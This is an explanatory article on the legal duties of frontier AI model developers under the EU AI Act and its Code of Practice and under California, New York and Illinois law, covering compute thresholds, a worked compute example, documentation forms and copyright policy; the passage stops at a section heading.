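# Release and documentation obligations of frontier AI model developers

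## What governs the release of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, interpret images and work through long tasks, and companies build it into many products. Only a few developers make such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Before August 2025, no statute in force in the EU or the United States dealt specifically with how they released them. Developers now have to assess, test, document and report on their frontier models around the time of release. These obligations began in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and will begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. A developer's obligations depend on where it offers the model, in what form, and what it has promised about its own conduct.

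### Models, products and weights

The American state laws base their definition of a frontier model on the term "foundation model". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which shares its wording with New York's law, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier model. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and imposes stricter duties on models that carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The American and EU categories overlap heavily but are not identical.

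A model is distinct from the products built on it. ChatGPT is a product that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models and adds a chat interface, standing instructions, content filters, search tools and rules for account holders. A bank can buy access to the same model and build a different product on it. EU law calls the finished product an AI system, and the firm that builds it on someone else's model a downstream provider. The release duties for frontier models fall on the model's developer, not the bank.

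The distinction also affects safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself, but filters, monitoring and restrictions on who may log in exist only in the service, so they disappear if somebody runs the model elsewhere.

Running a frontier model outside its developer's systems requires a copy of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Theft of the weights therefore defeats most other precautions.

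Developers make a model available in several ways, each of which gives up a different amount of control:

- **Internal deployment.** The developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without a public release.
- **Limited access.** The developer picks the users. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners through a programme named Fairwind, as Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported.
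- **Paid interface.** Customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers, through an app or from their own software. The developer keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can switch the service off.
- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights for download, and its control largely ends there.

Not all of these count as a release in law. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, and Illinois also exempts access for research. Internal deployment does not count either, although both laws attach separate duties to it. Limited access is harder to classify because the exemption depends on its "primary purpose", and a security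 firm with early access may be looking for bugs in its own software while also evaluating the model. The EU ties many of its duties to "placing on the market", which is when a provider first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business.

### Law, Code and company policy

In the EU, the AI Act legally binds a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must have a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data. Except for some open-source models, providers must also have technical documentation and information for downstream providers. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers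 and has had the power to investigate and fine them since August 2026.

In the United States, the duties come from state law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, though Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in the autumn of 2026 that it would eventually need to legislate on AI safety.

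The EU's Code of Practice is one voluntary way for a provider to meet its duties under the AI Act. A provider that does not sign still has the same duties and must show compliance by other means. The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more predictability, with enforcement focused on whether they keep to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signing does not provide a safe harbour, because the Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the AI Office could find against a signatory that had followed every measure.

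Company policy is the oldest of these sources and the easiest to change. A developer's safety framework is its standing policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. In the findings that open New York's act, the legislature credits the major developers with making such frameworks an industry practice but says that not all of them disclose enough. All three states require large developers to have a framework but leave most of its substance to them. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A threshold that a company chose voluntarily can therefore become enforceable against it, and a developer with an ambitious framework has more to comply with than one with a thin framework.

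The three sources increasingly overlap. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's powers began, OpenAI explained how its existing safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code.

### The Code's chapters and who signed them

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form on which a provider records, among other things, a model's design, permitted uses, training data and energy consumption. The Copyright chapter covers how a provider collects material from the web and handles complaints from rights holders. Both are open to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, and it contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments.

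The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code in September 2026. The best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others were Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The list was longer at first; Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025.

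xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter and has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta declined to sign the Code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories. Many of the signatories are small firms to which the Safety and Security chapter probably does not apply, so the length of the list is a poor guide to the Code's reach. For frontier models, only perhaps half a dozen companies' signatures matter, and Meta's absence matters more than the departure of several smaller companies.

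### How the rules came about

Frontier model developers began publishing safety documents before they were required to. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended uses and measured performance. Developers of frontier models later expanded the idea into the system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Safety frameworks also began as a voluntary practice. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

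The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models were due to apply a year later. The Act left much of the practical detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the rules applied.

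California's legislature passed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, put the group's recommendations into law with what an analysis for the California State Assembly called a "very light-touch approach". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped: a full shutdown capability, duties that began before training, annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties that scaled with the cost of computing.

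The obligations that remained rely on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives the government some means of checking it. The approach depends on those checks, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

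The version of New York's RAISE Act that went to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 would have banned the deployment of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is closer to California's law and contains no such ban. Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). None of the three states forbids the release of a model simply because it is too dangerous. Their laws instead put pressure on developers by requiring them to publish a framework, follow it and describe the risks truthfully.

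Two provisions that California dropped have returned in other states' laws. New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028. Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while Skadden sees an emerging patchwork. Each description is partly right. New York and Illinois prescribe the same basic contents for a transparency report, almost word for word, but the laws differ, mainly in their incident deadlines and audit requirements.

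Shutdown mechanisms also returned, though only as a pledge, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's objection that the call has no means of enforcement. In September, the White House had obtained a one-page accord from six companies on internal controls and outside auditors, without penalties or deadlines. On 3 December, the companies set a deadline, agreeing to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such pledges give the public more commitments to hold companies to, but they create no legal duty to document or report on a release.

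### When each set of rules applies

In the EU, duties apply before the AI Office can enforce them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change these dates. Under the American laws, duties are enforceable as soon as they apply.

| Rules | Adopted | Duties apply | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models placed on the market from 2 August 2025 | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
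| EU AI Act, models placed on the market earlier | 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | On signature | Not in itself; the AI Office enforces the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure statement, incident reports and whistleblower protection | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
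| Illinois SB 315, safety framework and audit | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois transparency report is missing from the table because its start date is unclear. The clause that requires it sets no later date, so on a plain reading it applies from 1 January 2027. But large developers must include summaries of assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires both the report and the framework from the same companies, and New York will from January.

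New York's 1 January deadline also applies to registration, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened the registration portal. In the EU, the AI Office's powers have begun to have some effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

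### The usual order of events

The Safety and Security chapter describes the fullest version of the process, which begins well before launch with the safety framework. In this framework, the developer sets out when it will test, who is responsible, and which levels of dangerous capability will require stronger safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

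During training, the developer runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it has fixed in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power or a development milestone. Before launch, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, develops scenarios for how harm could occur, tests the model for the relevant abilities, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

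The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its results with the risk tiers in its framework. It leaves a margin for error because testers may have missed some of what the model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards. A signatory goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it adds safeguards, restricts the model's use or keeps it off the market, and repeats the assessment.

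A developer reports on a model after deciding to release it. A signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) before placing the model on the market. The American transparency report goes to the public instead. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the developer to publish it before or at the same time as deployment. New York and Illinois set the same deadline, and both accept a system card that contains the required information.

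After launch, the developer monitors the model through user feedback, incident reports and external evaluations, and updates the Model Report when its understanding of the risks changes. The Code treats this monitoring as part of risk analysis, so a finding after launch can reopen the question of whether the risk is acceptable. Because staff may use a model heavily long before any customer does, the state laws require a large developer's framework to cover risk review before extensive internal use as well as before deployment.

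## Which developers and models are covered

Most release duties depend on how much computing went into training a model, measured in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. The EU has two thresholds for models and a relative threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. The American states have one threshold for models and a revenue test for their developers.

| Test | Where it applies | Effect |
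|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | EU | Probably a general-purpose AI model |
| More than 10^25 operations | EU | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computing | EU | Modifier probably becomes a provider |
| More than 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | Frontier model |
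| Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | California, New York, Illinois | A frontier developer becomes a "large" one |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. This definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.

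The indicator has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one narrow task. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify as general-purpose.

The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights. The Act's recitals associate that size with generality, but a model's size does not reliably predict whether it meets the threshold. Of the Commission's eight example models, one with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22. Another with only 600 million parameters reached 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data.

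The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them needs a good argument.

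### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as such. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. A provider can therefore submit a notification long before there is a finished model to test. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep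 monitoring the total, since later training may bring the model above it.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally does not carry systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its best evidence is probably benchmark results, achieved or forecast, showing that the model is well behind the most capable ones. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. A model that refuses dangerous requests still carries systemic risk in law, though its provider can count the refusals towards its duty to reduce that risk. The stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

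The Commission can bring a model below 10^25 operations into scope by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can request a reassessment six months or more after designation if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

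### Models from outside the EU

The EU's duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. The European Commission lists many ways to do this, including through an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app. A model supplied free of charge also counts if the supply is part of a commercial activity, and so does some internal use. If a developer uploads its model to an online repository, the developer is still the provider, not the repository's host.

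A developer can stay outside these rules by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. It would have to document a training process it had no part in, so it has a strong reason to check the licence first.

### The American tests

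*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts both the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes later towards the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. The New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts contain the same threshold and counting rule.

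A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model intending to use that much computing power, even if it never finishes or releases the model. The revenue test for large frontier developers includes affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as large. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue does not count as large, so it does not have to publish a safety framework, even if it trains one of the most capable models in the world.

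New York adopted this revenue test only in its 2026 amendment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original act identified large developers by their use of computing. The change reduced the number of companies with the heavier duties, and it most clearly benefits well-funded start-ups.

New York's act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research, and Empire AI, a research consortium. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

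In the United States, too, a developer's location matters little in practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three laws reach any developer whose models users in those states can access, which includes effectively every major frontier developer. The firm also reports that only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

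### A worked example

For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor is six because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, on 20 trillion tokens. The initial training run, known as pre-training, takes:

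6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A model pre-trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is at more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about a third of the American threshold. If the developer then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold too. The developer would not need a state transparency report for a version released straight after pre-training, but it would need one for the later version, even though both have the same number of parameters.

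Many large models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission gives the approximation for "dense" models, which use all their parameters, and defines the parameter count as the total. But its more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and inactive parameters add no operations. This suggests that the estimate for a mixture-of-experts model should count only active parameters. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters, of which 300 billion were active, using the total would overstate its pre-training compute by a factor of almost seven.

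A developer can also estimate the figure from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one European Commission example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 20,000 chips.

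The Commission counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the systemic-risk threshold. This covers training the model and generating synthetic data (text or other material produced by a model) that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. It can leave out computing used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

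The state laws have no comparable list. They mention the original run and later modifications but not synthetic data, so the same developer could reach one total for the EU and a different one for California. The European Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, while the state definitions give no margin. The example model would exceed the EU threshold even if its estimate were 30% lower, but its final total is only 6% above the American threshold, well within the Commission's margin. A developer that close to the threshold would be wise to publish the transparency report anyway.

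### Companies that modify someone else's model

In the EU, a provider's own later training does not create a new model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the main pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that, under the final guidelines, the test that uses computing power to decide whether a model is new applies only to downstream companies.

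A downstream company becomes a provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the European Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For the example model, that would be about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, almost as much as its entire pre-training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

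If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if that model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. If the developer of the example model kept its training figures secret, a company modifying the model could therefore become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the usual threshold.

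A developer that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the developer must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties.

The one-third criterion is a poor way to identify the most worrying modifications. Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes very little computing but can make the model much more dangerous. Someone who checked only the numerical test would conclude that they had no duties, but the criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that the change had significantly altered the systemic risk.

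The American laws contain no equivalent rule. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that lightly modifying another company's frontier model does not make someone a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly text omits that phrase and refers to anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This makes it easier to argue that the original developer's computing counts too, although it would be odd for a small firm to become a frontier developer by briefly fine-tuning a downloaded model.

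### Open-source releases

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to downstream providers, and appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what its developer trained it on or whether the developer respected copyright.

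The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Frontier models will usually exceed 10^25 operations, so the exemption mainly helps developers of smaller models.

To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The model does not qualify if the licence bans commercial use or requires large companies to obtain a separate licence. The licence can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are narrow, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The developer cannot charge for the model or offer it only through its own website with advertising, but can sell optional support.

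The New York act's exceptions do not include open-source models. Under all three state laws, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it.

### Computing as a proxy for risk

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and their results depend on the testers' skill and effort. A company hoping to avoid regulation would have little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. Computing is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes most small firms. The European Commission nevertheless calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

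A fixed compute threshold can become too lenient and too strict at the same time. As developers find better training methods and data, they can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so dangerous models may start to appear below the threshold. As budgets grow, more models also exceed it, and if the projection of more than 200 models over 10^26 operations by 2030 is right, many of them will probably be well behind the leaders.

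Distillation creates a more direct gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model acquires some of the larger model's abilities. Under the European Commission's counting rules, the small model's total does not include the computing used to train the larger one. Suppose the example model generates 10 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the data takes 6 × 10^24 operations and training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24. The total of 7.8 × 10^24 is below the EU's threshold, although the small model learned from one whose training compute was more than ten times the threshold. The gap may be narrower if the same company makes both models, because the Commission defines a model's life broadly and could treat the small model as a continuation of the larger one.

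The thresholds also exclude computing used after training. A model can often solve harder problems, without any change to its weights, if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and selects the best. Two companies could therefore obtain quite different capabilities from identical models.

These objections are more serious for the American laws than for the EU's. The Commission can designate an efficient or distilled model that falls below 10^25 operations, but it first has to learn that the model exists, which may not happen until after release. California, New York and Illinois have no such power, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under their laws, however dangerous it proves to be.

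Rules can instead define coverage by measured capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks to the systemic-risk test and has said it may also use them to identify general-purpose models. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but they become outdated as models improve, and a developer can't know the result until it has a model to test. Revenue and user numbers are easier to establish. They help show which developers can afford to comply or how far a model's effects might spread, but give little indication of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

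Another option is to let a regulator adjust the thresholds. The Commission can already do so through delegated acts, which amend details of an EU law without reopening the whole law. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the California State Assembly analysis. They also excluded foundation models below the computing threshold. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Legislature must adopt any change.

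California requires the department to consider whether developers can apply a definition early and easily, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can apply a definition based on training compute early and easily, but the result is hard for outsiders to verify because developers often keep their training figures secret.

The department's recommendations should also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier of AI development, which suggests raising the threshold as the leading models grow. The department will have to reconcile this with the Legislature's finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The EU has the same difficulty, since the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A new model as capable as the leaders of 2026 could therefore fall outside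 the strictest duties a few years later, when many more companies could build one.

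## Technical documentation, training-data summaries and copyright policy

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the summary has to be public. Providers of frontier models have all four duties even if they publish the weights.

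| Duty | Recipient | Contents | Due | Updates and retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, and national authorities through it, on request | At least the items in Annex XI | Complete when the model goes on the market | Kept up to date; signatories keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market |
| Information for downstream companies | Companies that intend to build the model into an AI system | At least the items in Annex XII | Available when the model goes on the market; signatories answer further questions within 14 days | As above |
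| Copyright policy | No set recipient | How the provider complies with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | No date in Article 53, but a policy has to precede data collection to have much effect | Signatories keep it up to date; no set retention period |
| Training summary | The public | The AI Office's template | By the time the model goes on the market | Reviewed every six months if training continues, or sooner after a major change; no set retention period |

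The ten-year period and the 14-day deadline come from the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* contains neither, so a provider that has not signed the Code has more freedom on both. The article also lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised European standard is published. Unlike the Code, such a standard would give providers that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

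### Documentation for the authorities

Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Its first section applies to every provider and covers the model's general description, design, training, data, computing and energy use. Its second section covers models with systemic risk, which signatories address under the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the first section of Annex XI with the information that downstream companies need. Signatories can use another format if they record the same information. The recommended lengths for the written answers in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* total about 3,000 words, so a completed form is much shorter than a typical system card. It is useful mainly for its figures, which developers of frontier models rarely publish.

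The table below fills in the main fields for the example model from the previous section, here named Heron-1. Its developer offers it only through a paid interface. The last column shows what the public would learn from the separate training summary.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and EU release date | Heron-1, 1 October 2026 | Same | Same | Same |
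| Architecture | Dense transformer | Same | Same | – |
| Parameters | 3.0 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion | – |
| Maximum input | 200,000 tokens | – | 200,000 tokens | – |
| Permitted uses | Usage policy; programming, research, office work | Same | Same | – |
| Hardware and software needed to run it | – | – | Not applicable (hosted by the developer) | – |
| Training method and main design choices | Pre-training, then reinforcement learning, with reasons | Same | – | – |
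| Sources of data | Web crawling, public datasets, private datasets, synthetic data | Same | Same | Same, with some names |
| Amount of training data | 2.0 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | – | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Data processing | Removal of duplicates and advertisements | Same | Same | – |
| Checks for unsuitable or biased data | Filters and their purpose | Same | – | Measures against illegal content |
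| Training time | 126 days; 2.5 × 10^6 H100-days | 3–6 months | – | – |
| Training computing | 1.1 × 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | – | – |
| Training energy | 8.4 × 10^4 MWh | Same | – | – |
| Computing in use | 6.0 × 10^16 operations per 100,000 tokens | Same | – | – |

The training time assumes 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. The energy figure assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling. The form also has fields for the licence, the distribution channels, evidence that a copy of the model is authentic, and any earlier model the provider based this one on.

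The AI Office receives the form only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for the items strictly necessary for its task. A national authority must go through the AI Office, and might do so when examining a high-risk product, such as a system that screens job applicants, built on another developer's model. Officials must keep what they receive confidential and secure. Because forms are supplied only on request, most could go unread by anyone in government. The duty still has some effect, because the provider has to produce the record at release and cannot easily write a more favorable one after something goes wrong.

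Article 53 requires the documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but the form has no field for them. For a model with systemic risk, the provider's risk reports supply most of the missing results. Other providers should keep their test results alongside the form. Providers also choose how to measure computing and energy unless the Commission adopts a common method in a delegated act. If a cloud company withholds the necessary information, the provider can enter "N/A" for energy and explain what is missing. Different providers' energy figures may therefore not be comparable.

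### Information for companies that build on the model

A bank that builds a loan-assessment system on Heron-1 has its own duties under the AI Act, and it cannot meet them if it knows nothing about the model. Article 53 therefore requires the model's provider to give such companies a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers:

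- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits and the usage policy
- the release date, distribution methods and licence
- the architecture, number of parameters, and types and maximum sizes of input and output
- the software, infrastructure and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider processed it.

Signatories must make this part of the form available without waiting for a request. They must also publish contact details and answer further questions within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the answers are needed to understand the model or comply with the Act.

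That right to ask questions matters because Annex XII does not list error rates, test results or known failures. A company could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model invents a figure when summarising a bank statement. For that information, it has to rely on the provider's general duty to explain the model's limitations, and the provider can withhold trade secrets.

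The Code is also less demanding than the annex in one respect. Annex XII requires the "number of parameters", but the form gives downstream companies only a range, which for Heron-1 is 100 billion to 500 billion. A signatory that discloses only the range has followed the Code, but the AI Office or a court could decide that the signatory has not met the Act's minimum.

Downstream companies do not receive the figure for training compute, although a company that modifies the model needs it to work out whether it has become a provider itself. If the company cannot find out or estimate the figure, the much lower default threshold applies. A company planning a large modification should ask for the figure, because a provider's refusal may leave it with duties it would otherwise not have.

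### Copyright policy

EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. If the right is reserved, developers need permission, except for scientific research. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting these reservations.

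The Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, apply the duty to have a copyright policy to every provider on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The stated reason is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. This wide reach is one of the Act's more contestable claims, since copyright law is normally territorial and recitals do not create obligations by themselves. A developer that copied European articles in California could argue that EU copyright law did not govern the copying, even though the Act requires it to have a policy.

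The Code's Copyright chapter sets out specific practices for meeting the general duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories may crawl only lawfully accessible content, may not bypass paywalls, and must exclude websites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. Their crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's operator does not want crawled, and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs. A signatory that runs a search engine must also ensure that opting out of AI training does not harm a website's place in the search index.

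After training, signatories must also take technical steps to make infringing outputs less likely, prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use, and provide a contact point for rights holders' complaints. They must consider complaints fairly, but can dismiss those that are plainly unfounded or repetitive.

An opt-out through robots.txt works best for publishers that control their own websites. A novelist cannot use it to protect a copy of her book on somebody else's site. A reservation made after a crawl also does not remove the text from a model already trained on it. The provider does not have to publish its copyright policy, although the Code encourages a public summary, so a rights holder may have to rely on the short description of opt-out measures in the training summary.

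### The public summary of training content

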